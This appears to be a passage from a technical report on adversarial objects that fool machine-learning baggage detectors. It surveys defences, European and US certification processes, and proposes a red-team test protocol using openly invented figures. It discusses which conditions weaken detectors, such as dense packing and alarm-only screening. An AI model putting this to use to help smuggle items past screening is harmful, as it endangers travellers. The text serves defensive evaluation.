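| Repeating texture | 0.2% | 30.5% | 60.2% |
| Camouflage texture | 0.3% | 39.6% | 56.4% |

This is much stronger evidence than a test with old patches. PBCAT gave up less than one point of AP on clean photographs and gained 40 points under a recomputed patch. It also helped against textures, although the training images contained none. (A later table in the paper gives 63.3% for the repeating texture instead of 60.2%.)

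A detector trained with square patches alone had an AP of 35.4% under the patch attack, slightly below that of the undefended detector. Adding the faint changes raised it to 72.8%, and selecting the most sensitive squares raised it to 77.6%. A supplier could therefore have "trained on adversarial patches" without improving its detector's robustness to them.

The benefit also depends on the detector. For FCOS, a single-stage detector, PBCAT raised AP under the patch attack only from 53.9% to 58.0%. For DN-DETR, which is transformer-based, AP rose from 2.4% to 56.3% under the patch attack but reached only 16.8% under the repeating texture. Li and colleagues did not test the YOLO family, because their method starts from a network already adversarially trained on ordinary photographs, and none was available for YOLO. A manufacturer with its own network design would have to train one first.

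Old patches would have made PBCAT look stronger too. When Li and colleagues computed T-SEA patches on an ordinary Faster R-CNN and tested the PBCAT version on them, AP was 90.9%. The 77.6% came from a different attack method, so recomputing the patches may explain only part of the gap.

There is little physical evidence for the detector. Li and colleagues ran it on four existing videos of people in adversarial clothing and reported that it detected the clothing in most frames, but gave no rate. The clothes came from two earlier papers, so the test used old patterns. They argue that digital tests are enough because attacks usually get weaker when printed. Attacks on X-ray scanners may weaken only slightly when made physically. In *X-Adv*, manufactured objects lowered mAP about as much as simulated ones when they stayed in their chosen positions, but less when they shifted.

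### Countermeasures for baggage detectors

*X-Adv* tested three countermeasures against its own attack. The first was data augmentation, with up to four random coloured shapes added to each extra training image. The second was adversarial training with objects from the attack. These are the digital results on OPIXray, with the undefended figures for SSD taken from the main experiment.

| Countermeasure | Detector | Clean mAP, before and after | Attacked mAP, before and after |
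|---|---|---|---|
| Random shapes | DOAM | 74.06% → 73.94% | 23.05% → 46.69% |
| Adversarial training | SSD | 72.23% → 73.49% | 19.20% → 53.47% |

Both defences barely reduced performance on clean scans, but with patches present the detector still performed well below its clean level. Adversarial training with faint, image-wide changes gave little protection here, although a similar approach raised AP under patches from 37.3% to 56.1% in tests by Li and colleagues.

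With manufactured objects in a real scanner, random shapes raised mAP under attack from 33.16% to 51.16%, and adversarial training reached 59.15%. Some objects again did much worse than the average. After adversarial training, average precision under attack was 89.18% for one kind of blade and 17.54% for another.

The researchers state that the objects used for testing differed from those used in adversarial training, but they don't say whether they computed the test objects against the retrained detectors. If they used the undefended detectors, the figures after training only measure performance against an attack computed before the defence was added, and a recomputed attack would probably lower them. The code is public, so anyone with a defended detector could check.

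The third countermeasure was a classifier that labels scans as attacked or clean. The researchers trained it on objects made with an earlier attack method and tested it on scans containing *X-Adv* objects. Its accuracy was 57% to 63% on OPIXray and 75% to 77% on HiXray, and they concluded that it failed to generalise.

The same table also reports an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of between 96.5% and 98.9%. The AUC is the chance that a random attacked scan gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. The classifier therefore ranked the scans almost perfectly, and its low accuracy must come mostly from a badly placed cut-off. An operator could set the cut-off using clean bags alone, for example at the score that 2% of them exceed. This countermeasure may therefore be better than the paper suggests, at least against an attacker who doesn't know about it. The researchers computed the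 objects to fool only the detector, so nobody knows how well the classifier would do against an attacker who targeted both.

### What a certificate proves

Every result so far depends on how good the attack was. A certified defence avoids this dependence by proving that no patch within a stated limit can succeed. Masking, shown here in simplified form, is one way to do this.

1. Choose the largest patch the proof should cover, and a set of masks such that at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it lies.
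2. Make one copy of the image for each mask, blank the masked area, and run the detector on every copy.
3. Report an object if the detector finds it in any copy.

Suppose the detector finds a knife in every masked copy of a clean image, and an attacker then adds a patch. One of the masks covers the patch completely, so that masked copy is identical to the one made from the clean image with the same mask, and the detector still finds the knife in it. This holds for any pattern, printed or digital, as long as the patch changes nothing outside its own area.

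The proof holds only if the masks leave enough of the knife visible, so small objects are hard to certify. Reporting anything found in any masked copy also produces more false alarms. If 100 masks are enough for one patch, two patches need all 4,950 pairs of masks, and three need 161,700 triples. In a flat X-ray image, an added object mainly affects the pixels it overlaps, so the proof could in principle apply there too, but a passenger can pack as many objects as the bag will hold.

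Some certified defences raise an alert and make no prediction when they suspect a patch. Yu and colleagues consider this undesirable, but it may be acceptable at a checkpoint because staff can open the bag.

In the benchmark, the two certified defences had an AP of about 69% on YOLOv3 with one patch per image, while PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet had about 87%. Both figures were measured against a single attack, T-SEA, so the 69% is not the share of people that the proofs cover. The comparison shows that the certified defences had lower ordinary performance, but it does not measure the guarantees they provide.

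Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They write mainly about classifiers and about certificates that limit the size of a change and not its area. Randomised smoothing, a common method, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The certified radius is

r = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two classes (with a margin for sampling error), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, r is 0.64, so no change with a Euclidean size below 0.64 can alter the result. But changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 has a size of 1, so this certificate gives no guarantee against a patch.

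Cullen and colleagues raise this kind of mismatch as one of their main objections, since an attacker need not respect the limit in the proof. They also point out that a certificate guarantees that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label is certified on every image, and an already attacked image can be certified too. Attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their search. Cullen and colleagues also warn of security theatre, because a buyer who hears "guaranteed" may drop other precautions.

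The objection about correctness matters less in a test than in use, because a tester knows what is in each bag and can limit the count to knives that the detector finds and the proof covers. The result applies to other bags only as far as the test bags represent them.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the obvious reply, that partial protection is still protection. Evaluators can make a stronger version of this argument, because a bound, however narrow, is the only result here that doesn't depend on the tester's skill as an attacker. A better attack could lower the 77.6% for PBCAT, but it wouldn't invalidate a correct proof. Testers still need skill to choose a realistic limit and to write code that does what the proof assumes, but other people can check both.

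A tester can combine proofs and attacks to bound a detector's worst-case performance. Suppose a test includes 1,000 knives. A proof guarantees that the detector will report 400 of them under any patch up to a certain size, and the detector still reports 750 under the strongest adaptive attack tried within that limit. Under the worst possible patches of that size, it would report between 400 and 750. A stronger attack or a better proof can narrow this range.

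## What certification of automated baggage screening tests today

An airport cannot use software that detects prohibited items until a government approves it on the basis of laboratory tests. Public documents from Europe and the United States describe tests that measure how often equipment finds a threat and how often it raises a false alarm. No public document seems to describe a test with objects optimised to fool the software. Governments keep the detailed standards secret, so such a test may still exist.

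### The European route

The member states of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental organisation, share a laboratory programme called the Common Evaluation Process. As ECAC describes it, equipment goes through roughly these steps.

1. The manufacturer requests a test and describes the exact configuration of its equipment.
2. A test centre in one of the participating countries tests that configuration against a performance standard, using a method that all the centres share.
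3. A management group endorses the results, and ECAC lists the configurations that met the standard on its website.
4. Each country's aviation security authority decides whether to approve the equipment for its own airports.

In January 2020 the European Commission recognised the process as a precondition for approving security equipment in the EU. Equipment that passes is automatically eligible for EU approval and the EU Stamp marking.

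Six countries contribute to the process: France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) joined as an associated authority on 9 June 2025.

ECAC warns that its evaluation is not an approval or certification, which remains the job of national authorities. The trade press often ignores this distinction. For example, Passenger Terminal Today reported in April 2026 that an automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS) made by Smiths Detection had gained "ECAC certification".

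Countries can also approve software before it appears on ECAC's list. According to a company announcement in ASDNews' *Smiths Detection Becomes 1st and Only Supplier* (2024), the Dutch counter-terrorism authority approved the Smiths software after TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested it. Germany then approved the software too, and it appeared on ECAC's list about 18 months after the Dutch approval.

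Automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS) entered EU law in March 2023, through Implementing Regulation 2023/566. *Assessment Report on the Relevance of the Existing Detection Requirements*, a 2024 study by consultants for the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes the rules. A system must detect prohibited items in baggage and raise an alarm, and the rules set three standards for this. The details are in an attachment to a Commission decision that the EU does not publish, so outsiders cannot see which items a system must find, how often it must find them, or how the three standards differ.

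The same study quotes a 2023 Commission document on the purpose of such standards. When the Commission allows a new technology such as automated detection, it wants the right security outcome against existing threats and no new vulnerabilities. An object that fools a neural network but not a person would be a new vulnerability, so the Commission's stated aim covers such objects even if its test does not.

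### The systems on the list

On 7 January 2026, ECAC (2026) listed software by SeeTrue, which writes detection software for other manufacturers' scanners. The 10 April list added the Smiths system, and the 28 July update still included only these two, both at Standard 1 (ECAC, 2026).

| | SeeTrue | Smiths Detection |
|---|---|---|
| First listed | 7 January 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
| Scanners | Analogic ConneCT, Rapiscan 920CT | HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX; Model S added by July |
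| Detection software | Version 41.11.0 | Version 20-72-11; version 20-78-41 added by July |
| Trays | Three part numbers | Three part numbers in April, six in July |

Both systems use CT, for which no attack results have been published.

A test result is valid only for the listed configuration. ECAC's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* (2025), a letter to Smiths about a different product category, defines a configuration as a unique combination of detection hardware, auxiliary hardware, detection software and concept of operations, the document that sets out how staff use the equipment. Trays count as auxiliary hardware, which makes sense because the scanner X-rays the tray along with the bag. The letter also limits how airports may use the equipment, because the evaluation covers containers of liquid only up to two litres.

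These narrow terms suit a test for adversarial objects, because an attack computed on one version of a network may fail on the next. Changes by the manufacturer are harder to handle. ECAC uses a code to mark changes that the management group has endorsed as not affecting detection. The Smiths entry lists a change with this code, dated 20 May 2026, and a further notification without the code, dated 28 July. The list does not describe how a laboratory checked the second software version.

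ECAC's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)*, an older letter with a reference number from 2022, describes a German test centre handling a change by reviewing evidence that the manufacturer had supplied to support it. That may be enough for a new tray, but it would be a weak check on a retrained network, because two networks can find ordinary knives equally well and still differ in how easily an optimised object fools them. It is not public whether the test centres handle changes to APIDS software in the same way.

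### Alarm-only screening

Under alarm-only screening, a screener sees only the images the software flags. Airports have long used this method to search hold baggage for explosives. Passengers cannot reach the hold during a flight, so a knife there poses no threat and the software only has to find bombs. In 2024 the EASA study still described alarm-only screening of cabin bags as something the industry expected. By April 2026, Passenger Terminal Today reported that the Smiths system had approval for alarm-only use. A company announcement published by World Border Congress, *Smiths Detection Secures ECAC Certification for AI‑Driven Cabin Baggage Screening*, promotes the system as a way for operators to "bypass routine image review".

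The bag also goes through explosive detection, but that is little help if the software misses a knife, because a steel blade does not resemble an explosive. According to EASA, explosive detection systems classify materials by density and effective atomic number, while an APIDS classifies items by shape. EU rules also set conditions on the bags. For example, with one class of explosive detection system, passengers must take out liquids and large electronics before the software may clear some bags without a human checking them.

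We can see the effect of removing the screener with a simple calculation. Let m be the share of items that the software misses, and h the share of those that a screener looking at the same image would also miss:

share let through with a screener = m · h

share let through under alarm-only screening = m

Suppose m is 8% with an ordinary object in the bag and 35% with an optimised one, and h is 30%.

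| | Ordinary object | Optimised object | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener examines every image | 2.4% | 10.5% | 8.1 points |
| Alarm-only screening | 8% | 35% | 27 points |

The same attack gains more than three times as much under alarm-only screening. The 30% figure for h is invented, and h might well rise under attack. The added object also clutters the image for the screener, and a screener who trusts the software may look less carefully at a bag without a box on it. If h were 60% for the optimised object, 21% would get through, still well below 35%. *X-Adv* relied on this human check as a safeguard.

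APIDS miss some items even without an attack. In interviews summarised in the EASA study, suppliers reported detection rates above 80% for almost all types of item, and often above 90%, with false alarm rates from almost zero to 10%. These figures do not come from the ECAC tests, and the study treats them as rough estimates because the suppliers used different sets of items.

### The American route

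In the United States, TSA sets the standards and runs most of the tests. TSA's *Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2019) describes three main stages.

In certification testing, the Department of Homeland Security's Transportation Security Laboratory usually measures the probability of detection and the false alarm rate. If the equipment meets the standard, TSA sends the manufacturer a certification letter for the configuration tested. In qualification testing, a TSA facility spends between two weeks and two months checking the other technical requirements. Operational testing follows at airports, with the staff who will use the equipment. It can include threat-inject tests, in which someone carries a test item through a working checkpoint without the screeners knowing.

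The guidebook also explains how TSA decides whether equipment has met a requirement, typically at 90% confidence. In an invented example, the required detection rate is 90% and the equipment detects 184 of 200 items, or 92%. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 95%. Because this includes rates below 90%, TSA would call the requirement "demonstrated without statistical confidence". If the whole interval were above 90%, TSA would call the requirement demonstrated with confidence. This is a sensible way to report an average detection rate for the items tested, but not a worst case.

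This procedure does not rule out adversarial objects. According to the guidebook, threat-inject items should represent the range of possible threats, and intelligence staff advise on what adversaries do and prefer. An optimised object could enter the test this way, but intelligence about past attempts will not cover an attack that nobody has tried yet, so someone on the test team would have to compute it.

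TSA also tests cyber resilience, with vulnerability scans and penetration tests. The guidebook defines the attack surface as the points in a system's architecture where an attacker could gain entry to compromise it. A passenger who packs an object optimised to fool the classifier doesn't need to break into the system, because the scanner is built to accept bags. A team that read the definition narrowly could therefore find the computers secure without considering the contents of bags as a means of attack.

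TSA has since certified software of this kind. On 28 August 2026 Passenger Terminal Today reported that Smiths Detection's prohibited-item software, which uses machine learning to flag bags that need an operator's attention, had achieved "Level 2AB". The article describes this level as TSA's most rigorous standard for detecting explosives at checkpoints. The certification may well involve other tests, but this description gives no evidence about how well the software finds other prohibited items such as guns or knives, with or without an attack.

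### Synthetic images and irrelevant details

The U.S. Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wants to use synthetic images both to train detection software and to add to certification tests. The United States described these plans in *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2026 paper for a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). TSA is piloting a system that generates images of bags containing various test objects. The paper favours images based on the physics of X-rays because they allow precise and repeatable experiments.

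Synthetic images could make a test much broader. Packing and scanning a thousand different bags takes weeks, while software can generate a thousand images overnight. Physics-based images also avoid the errors that ordinary blending makes where objects overlap.

If a manufacturer trains a detector on images from one generator, the detector also learns that generator's peculiarities, such as unusually clean edges. A certification test with images from the same generator could then overstate how well the detector works on real bags. The ICAO paper doesn't address this risk, and it reports no comparison between results on synthetic images and real bags. TSA's guidebook is stricter. It allows simulation to supplement qualification and operational tests but never to replace them, and it calls for the evaluator to confirm first that the simulation model is accredited.

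TSA and its parent department are also developing a strategy for testing AI, which includes checking whether the algorithms respond to actual threats and not to irrelevant details. If every training image of a gun showed it in the same type of tray, a detector might learn to recognise the tray and so miss guns in other trays. A tester could find this fault by swapping the trays or by mapping which pixels affect the score most.

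This check is useful, but a detector can pass it and still be vulnerable to attack. Even if the detector responds only to the blade on clean images, an optimised object changes the image so that this response falls below the alarm threshold. A test without such an object cannot measure the drop.

The ICAO paper does not mention adversarial objects, so testing for them was not among the checks that TSA chose to present to other governments. But the paper is a five-page overview for aviation officials, and readers can infer little from the omission about what the laboratory does in private.

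### Earlier interest in countermeasures

Testing a machine against an opponent who tries to beat it is an old idea in aviation security. In the early 1990s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a protocol for testing automated explosive detectors that called on the agency to describe any likely countermeasures the equipment should face. Manufacturers could set the detection threshold before a test but not change it once the test began. The National Research Council published the protocol after its committee helped revise it.

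The protocol also said that if the detector's response depended on where the explosive was in the bag, the FAA should consider extra tests with the explosive in the most disadvantageous locations. Such tests would have searched for the worst case decades before anyone computed an adversarial patch. The machines of the time measured physical properties such as nitrogen content, so a countermeasure meant something that disturbed the measurement. In a learned detector, the network can misclassify the explosive even when the measurement is perfect.

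In a request for information, the Transportation Security Laboratory asked companies for ways to test advanced machine learning algorithms. Its aims included identifying adversarial techniques that could make an algorithm respond incorrectly and finding weaknesses in how algorithms classify and locate concealed threats.

The request survives as an undated copy on a commercial tenders website, and no official page for it has turned up. It appears to date from between 2017 and 2019, because it refers to Federal Business Opportunities, a government website that closed in late 2019, and has an industry code that the United States introduced in 2017. If the copy is genuine, the laboratory knew of the problem several years before *X-Adv*. The request is not evidence that a test followed. It was explicitly not a commitment to buy anything, and no public result seems to exist.

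### After the equipment is installed

Certification shows how equipment performed on the day of the test. In October 2023, Tina Won Sherman of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told a House subcommittee that TSA did not ensure that its technologies kept meeting detection requirements at airports, repeating a finding from 2019 (Sherman, 2023, *Aviation Security*). The evidence came from Department of Homeland Security tests in 2015 and 2016 on a sample of explosives trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners in use. Some units no longer met the requirements, and TSA officials blamed poor maintenance.

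In routine calibration of an explosives detection system, staff scan a kit of items with different densities and check that the screen shows them correctly. A machine can pass this check even though its ability to detect explosives has declined.

GAO recommended that TSA develop and carry out a process for checking how well screening equipment detects threats after installation. By October 2023, TSA had partly done so. It required a first review within 6 to 12 months of deployment and periodic reviews after that, but its rules for the periodic reviews were vague, and it expected to fix them by the end of the year. It had also begun to check CT scanners for checked baggage against a national standard for image quality. TSA may have completed this work since then.

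GAO's finding concerns explosives-detection equipment. A neural network does not wear out like a sensor, but the scanner that supplies its images can deteriorate, and what people pack changes. Attack methods also improve while the approved software stays the same, so a detector that withstood the best attack in the year it was certified may fail against a later one. An image-quality check would not reveal this weakness, because the scanner would still be producing good images.

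TSA officials said that they could not test with live explosives in airports, so they turned to indirect measures. This obstacle matters less for prohibited items such as knives, which can be carried through a checkpoint under controlled conditions, as testers already do in threat-inject tests.

### Legal duties and general standards

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, do not apply directly to high-risk AI systems in aviation security equipment, because the Act lists the EU's civil aviation security regulation in Section B of Annex I. Instead, Article 102 amends that regulation to require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed rules on the technical specifications and approval of security equipment that uses AI.

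One of those requirements, Article 15, calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, and it names adversarial examples. EU law therefore requires the Commission to consider the problem when it writes new rules for APIDS. It does not require manufacturers to run a test, and "take into account" leaves the Commission a lot of freedom. The APIDS standards also entered EU law more than a year before the Act. The Commission may have revised them since, but the text is not public.

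General guidance on testing AI covers attacks more explicitly. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European standards body ETSI, treats adversarial attacks as one of the main ways to test a machine learning component and describes both white-box and black-box attacks.

The report covers only part of the testing a baggage detector needs. Most of its attacks alter an image file, and its contents list has no section on physical patches or objects. It also excludes integration testing, of the component together with the rest of the system. An attack through a real scanner depends on that integration, because the object has to keep its effect when the scanner turns it into an image.

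ETSI also suggests ways to decide when to stop testing, including neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the test inputs have activated. This is a doubtful stopping rule for a security test, because a tester could activate every unit with ordinary bags and never try an attack. ETSI's report cites a 2019 paper by Dong and colleagues that found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness.

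NIST's 2025 terminology can help a tester specify which kind of attacker a test covers, but it sets no pass mark for a detector. Neither document binds a manufacturer unless a law or contract refers to it.

### What is missing and what is secret

The European and American authorities restrict different documents, and each could contain the answer to a different question.

| Question | What is public | Where the answer would be |
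|---|---|---|
| Which items must the software find, and how often? | The EU has three standards; no figures | The unpublished Commission decision; TSA's classified detection standards |
| Do laboratories use objects optimised to fool the software? | No public description of such a test | The laboratories' test methods and plans |
| How often did a listed product miss an item? | Only that it met Standard 1 | Test reports |
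| How well do US checkpoints find test items? | The general procedure | Threat-inject results |

ECAC shares test reports on explosive detection with all its member states under confidentiality rules, and it probably does the same for APIDS. TSA treats each day's threat-inject results as sensitive and classifies the compiled results as secret. This secrecy is reasonable because a list of what a scanner misses would help anyone trying to get something past it.

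Test results can stay secret even if the kind of test is public. ETSI publishes a list of attack methods, and the FAA's protocol stated that equipment might be tested against countermeasures, though it did not name them. Airport operators can learn from today's public documents which software version and which trays a laboratory tested, but not whether the laboratory tried to defeat the software.

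## A test protocol for a baggage-screening detector

The nine proposed steps below test whether a passenger could pack an object that stops the software from reporting a prohibited item. No agency seems to have published such a protocol, and nobody seems to have publicly run all nine steps on one scanner. Most of the parts already exist in the rules for testing other security equipment or in research on camera patches.

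The protocol's steps follow the order of red-teaming, in which a team plays the attacker. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The team agrees on the scope, gathers information, finds out where data enters the model, attacks it, works out what the failures mean for the system's purpose, and reports. Smith and colleagues want the team to be independent of the developers and safe from career retribution.

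| Step | Input | Output | Stop when | Error it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the attacker | Threat assessment | Limits on the attacker's knowledge and means | Another laboratory could apply every limit without asking | An attacker nobody listed |
| 2. Freeze the configuration | Scanner, software, settings | List of all components | The list matches the machine before and after testing | A test version that differs from the one airports receive |
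| 3. Measure clean and control miss rates | Packed bags, ordinary objects | Miss rates by condition, false alarm rate | Every condition has its planned number of bags | Controls that absorb more than the optimised objects |
| 4. Attack digitally | Model weights, clean scans | The strongest attacks found | Several fresh attempts in a row bring no gain | A weak attack |
| 5. Simulate scans | Attacks, simulator, matching real scans | Estimated miss rates by condition | The simulator meets its tolerance, or the tester drops it for that condition | Physical effects that the simulator leaves out |
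| 6. Scan physical objects | Test objects, controls, stand-ins for threats | Measured miss rates and gain over control | The planned bags are done, including new ones for the worst conditions | Stand-ins that the detector treats differently from real items |
| 7. Test the whole lane | Screeners, procedures, test bags | Share of items that get through | The planned runs are done, or staff recognise the test | Staff who are more careful than usual |
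| 8. Decide | All the results | Pass or fail | The laboratory has applied the rule once | A rule chosen to fit the results |
| 9. Retest after updates | New version, stored scans, old objects | New decision | The new version has faced a newly computed attack | A weakness that the update introduced |

TSA's guidebook contains precedents for freezing the configuration, measuring ordinary miss rates, testing the lane and retesting after changes. White-box attacks are routine in research, but no public document describes a certification laboratory running them on a baggage detector. *X-Adv* is the only published precedent for scanning optimised objects. Yuan and Zhang checked a simulator for cameras condition by condition, but there is apparently no precedent for baggage scanners. A pass rule that limits the result in the worst condition seems to be new, although the FAA's protocol from the 1990s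 came close.

### The attacker, the configuration and the baseline

In this hypothetical case, an airport wants to use a CT scanner with detection software version 5.2 for alarm-only screening, and a laboratory has to decide whether the software is good enough. All the figures for this scanner are made up.

The laboratory first describes the attacker. For computer-security threats, TSA's guidebook lists each actor's most likely and most dangerous course of action, and the same two categories suit a passenger with an optimised object. The most likely attacker computes the object on a surrogate model, and the most dangerous one has a stolen copy of the detector's model. The laboratory tests both but bases its decision on the most dangerous one. Either attacker controls only the contents of the bag and cannot change them once it is on the belt, much as Yuan and Zhang assume that nobody alters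 a patch after sticking it on. The laboratory also limits the size, weight and number of added objects, and reports these limits to the aviation authority because the result will not apply beyond them.

The next step is to freeze the configuration. TSA's list of items to record includes hardware, firmware, software, databases and settings. For a learned detector, the list also needs the weights, the alarm threshold and every step that processes the image before it reaches the network. Smith and colleagues warn that someone could subvert a system just by swapping the saved model or editing a threshold in a settings file. Comparing digital fingerprints of each file from before and after testing would reveal either change. During TSA's airport tests, the test team watches the vendor's maintenance staff and records any attempt to read system logs, change the configuration or update files.

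For the baseline, the laboratory divides the bags into cells, each with a different combination of conditions. Clutter should be one of the conditions, because earlier work cited by Hossain and colleagues found that it substantially lowers detection rates. Our laboratory combines three classes of prohibited item with four ways of packing to make 12 cells, and packs 50 bags for each. The software misses 30 of the 600 items (5%) with nothing added to the bags, and 42 (7%) with an ordinary object added to each.

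The controls have to absorb about as much radiation as the optimised objects, which don't exist yet. If the controls later turn out to absorb more, they will hide more items by themselves and make the attack gain look too small. The laboratory then has to replace them and repeat the control scans.

The test also includes scans of 600 harmless bags, and the software raises an alarm on 48 of them (8%). Without a limit on false alarms, a vendor could pass the test by setting the threshold so low that nearly every bag triggers an alarm.

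### The digital attack and the tester's access

The tester now attacks the clean scans on a computer, allowing only changes that an added object could make to the beam. One run is not enough, so the tester has to repeat the attack with several loss functions and random starting points. The tester also has to attack any defence together with the detector.

In our example, the best attack makes the software miss 17% of items after the first round, 22% after the second and 24% after the third. Three more rounds with new starting points bring no improvement, so the tester stops. This tester has run out of ideas, but a stronger attack may still exist, so it would be useful to have a second team search separately for a fixed time.

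The laboratory also tries the attack without using the model's weights. Objects designed using a surrogate model cause a miss rate of 10%, and an attack that uses only the software's scores raises it to 14%. If the laboratory had lacked the weights, it would have reported 14% as the highest miss rate it could cause.

White-box access gives the stricter test because a tester who has the weights can run every attack that an outsider could and can also compute gradients. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that many black-box attacks are inefficient versions of white-box ones. Smith and colleagues go further in their table of what an assessment needs. They rate the trained model, the training data and the evaluation data as critical for the adversarial part, meaning that the team can't complete it satisfactorily without them.

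Gradients can also be misleading, for example when a defence adds randomness. The laboratory should therefore run the query attack even when it has the weights, and continue testing with whichever attack works best.

There is also a case for black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit and notes that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A white-box attack on a file of weights might miss something the finished product does to the image. This is a good reason to scan real objects on the finished product later, but those scans do not make up for a weak attack at this stage.

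Vendors may refuse to hand over a model that cost them years of work. At leading AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers often get only black-box access, and the developer decides whether they get more. An aviation authority is in a stronger position because it can withhold approval. Casper and colleagues also describe ways to test a model without taking it away:

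- The vendor keeps the model on its own server and runs the tester's code there. The tester can write the code on a mock model first. Some outputs would allow the tester to reconstruct the weights, so the two sides need a way to settle objections to particular requests.
- The tester works in a secure room at the vendor's site. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already work on site at nuclear facilities.
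- A contract binds the tester to confidentiality and rules out conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

The contract can accompany either of the other two arrangements. If the vendor refuses all three, the laboratory can still test with surrogate models and queries, but there is no reliable factor for converting a black-box result into a white-box one. Smith and colleagues want the final report to state what the team could not assess and what risk that leaves. The authority should also not accept the weaker test on the same terms as a white-box test, because that would give every vendor a reason to refuse access.

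A vendor might offer published results for its defence instead, but these depend heavily on the detector. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the NAPGuard defence kept an average AP of 88.50% under hiding attacks when protecting YOLOv3, but only 57.75% with D-DETR.

### Simulated and physical scans

The digital attack shows what the software can get wrong, but it leaves out much of what happens inside the scanner. The laboratory therefore checks a simulator against real scans, then uses it to simulate complete scans. Yuan and Zhang used separate views for calibration and for the final measurement. The laboratory should likewise use separate bags for each, or the simulator will look more accurate than it is.

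The laboratory packs ten new bags for each of the 12 cells with early versions of the test objects, scans them, and simulates the same 120 bags. The scanner's software misses 16 items in the real scans and 15 in the simulated ones. These totals are close, but in one cell of densely packed bags the software misses five of ten real items, while the simulation predicts one. With ten bags, the difference could be due to chance, but the laboratory stops relying on the simulator for that cell and plans extra physical tests there. In the other 11 cells, it uses the simulator to choose the objects that cause the most misses.

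For any threat too dangerous to handle, the physical test needs a harmless stand-in that looks the same to the detector. The National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) recommended checking any standard test article against the real threat materials, on machines from at least two manufacturers. For a learned detector, the laboratory can scan real items and stand-ins in the same bags and compare the scores. Matching scores may not be enough, because an optimised object can exploit fine details that make no difference in a clean scan. The laboratory should therefore repeat the comparison with some optimised objects in the bags, at least for items it can handle safely.

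Then it scans the original 600 bags again with the optimised objects in place of the controls. Each bag first makes one trip along the conveyor, so that its contents shift as they would in use. The software now misses 57 items (9.5%).

The physical miss rate is much lower than the 24% from the digital attack, which could put every object where it worked best. The misses are also unevenly spread. The densely packed cell that the simulator got wrong has 14 misses in 50 bags, compared with 5 for the controls, and no other cell has more than 7.

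The highest of 12 results is partly due to luck, so the laboratory packs 100 new bags for each of the three worst cells. The software misses 26, 11 and 9 items in the three new sets.

The test result can also be misleading if the software has learned to recognise the test itself. ETSI warns testers to make sure that a system does not recognise their adversarial examples and bypass its normal operation. This can happen without any cheating by the vendor. If its engineers add scans of the laboratory's objects to the training data, the next version will do well on those objects and perhaps on no others.

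### The whole lane

TSA evaluates equipment, operators and procedures together, and a lane test for an optimised object should do so too. Screeners can raise or lower the number of items that get through. Suppose the software misses a share m of the items, and screeners wrongly clear a share c of the bags that it correctly flagged. Under alarm-only screening:

share let through = m + (1 − m) · c

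If every correct alarm stopped the bag, c would be zero. But a screener who has seen many false alarms may dismiss a correct one, especially if the added object makes the image hard to read.

Our laboratory sends 60 bags with optimised objects through a practice lane staffed by working screeners. The software misses six of the objects, and screeners wrongly clear three of the 54 bags it flags, so nine objects (15%) get through. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 27%, so the test is too small to decide whether the system passes, but the three wrongly cleared alarms are a reason to review screener training and procedures.

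The main weakness of a threat-inject test is that people behave differently when they know about it, so TSA's rules keep the details from staff. The staff don't know who carries the test items, where the team stores them or when the runs will happen, and the team varies the timing. If nobody finds the item, the carrier does not reveal the test. The operators also use new equipment for one week to 30 days before the recorded test begins, so that the results don't reflect their first days with it.

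Testers should not use optimised objects in working airports, at least at first. TSA already brings its officers into a test facility to operate equipment, and testing in a closed practice lane there would keep the objects away from passengers. Airport trials could use the ordinary control objects to measure how often screeners wrongly clear an alarm.

### The pass rule

The laboratory wrote down its pass rule before the first scan. The software passes only if it meets both of these limits:

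- The 95% upper bound on the average gain over control is no more than 5 percentage points.
- In each of the three worst cells, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate with optimised objects, measured on new bags, is no more than 20%.

The detector also has to meet the existing standards for ordinary detection and false alarms. The limits of 5 points and 20% are invented, and an authority would have to set its own based on how much risk it will accept.

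The average gain is 9.5% minus 7%, or 2.5 percentage points. To find the upper bound, the laboratory compares the two scans of each bag. The software missed the item only with the optimised object in 30 bags, and only with the control in 15. These counts give an upper bound of about 4.3 points, so the software meets the first limit.

With 100 new bags in a cell, the software can miss at most 13 items and still meet the 20% limit. If the true miss rate were 20%, the chance of 13 or fewer misses would be below 5%. Two of the three cells pass, with 11 and 9 misses. The densely packed cell has 26 misses and an upper bound of about 34% on the miss rate, so version 5.2 fails.

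TSA's guidebook would describe the result in that cell as "not demonstrated without statistical confidence". The 26% estimate is above the limit, but the 90% confidence interval starts at about 19%, so the true rate could still be below the limit. The pass rule here is stricter than a rule based on the estimate alone, because the vendor has to show that the rate is low enough.

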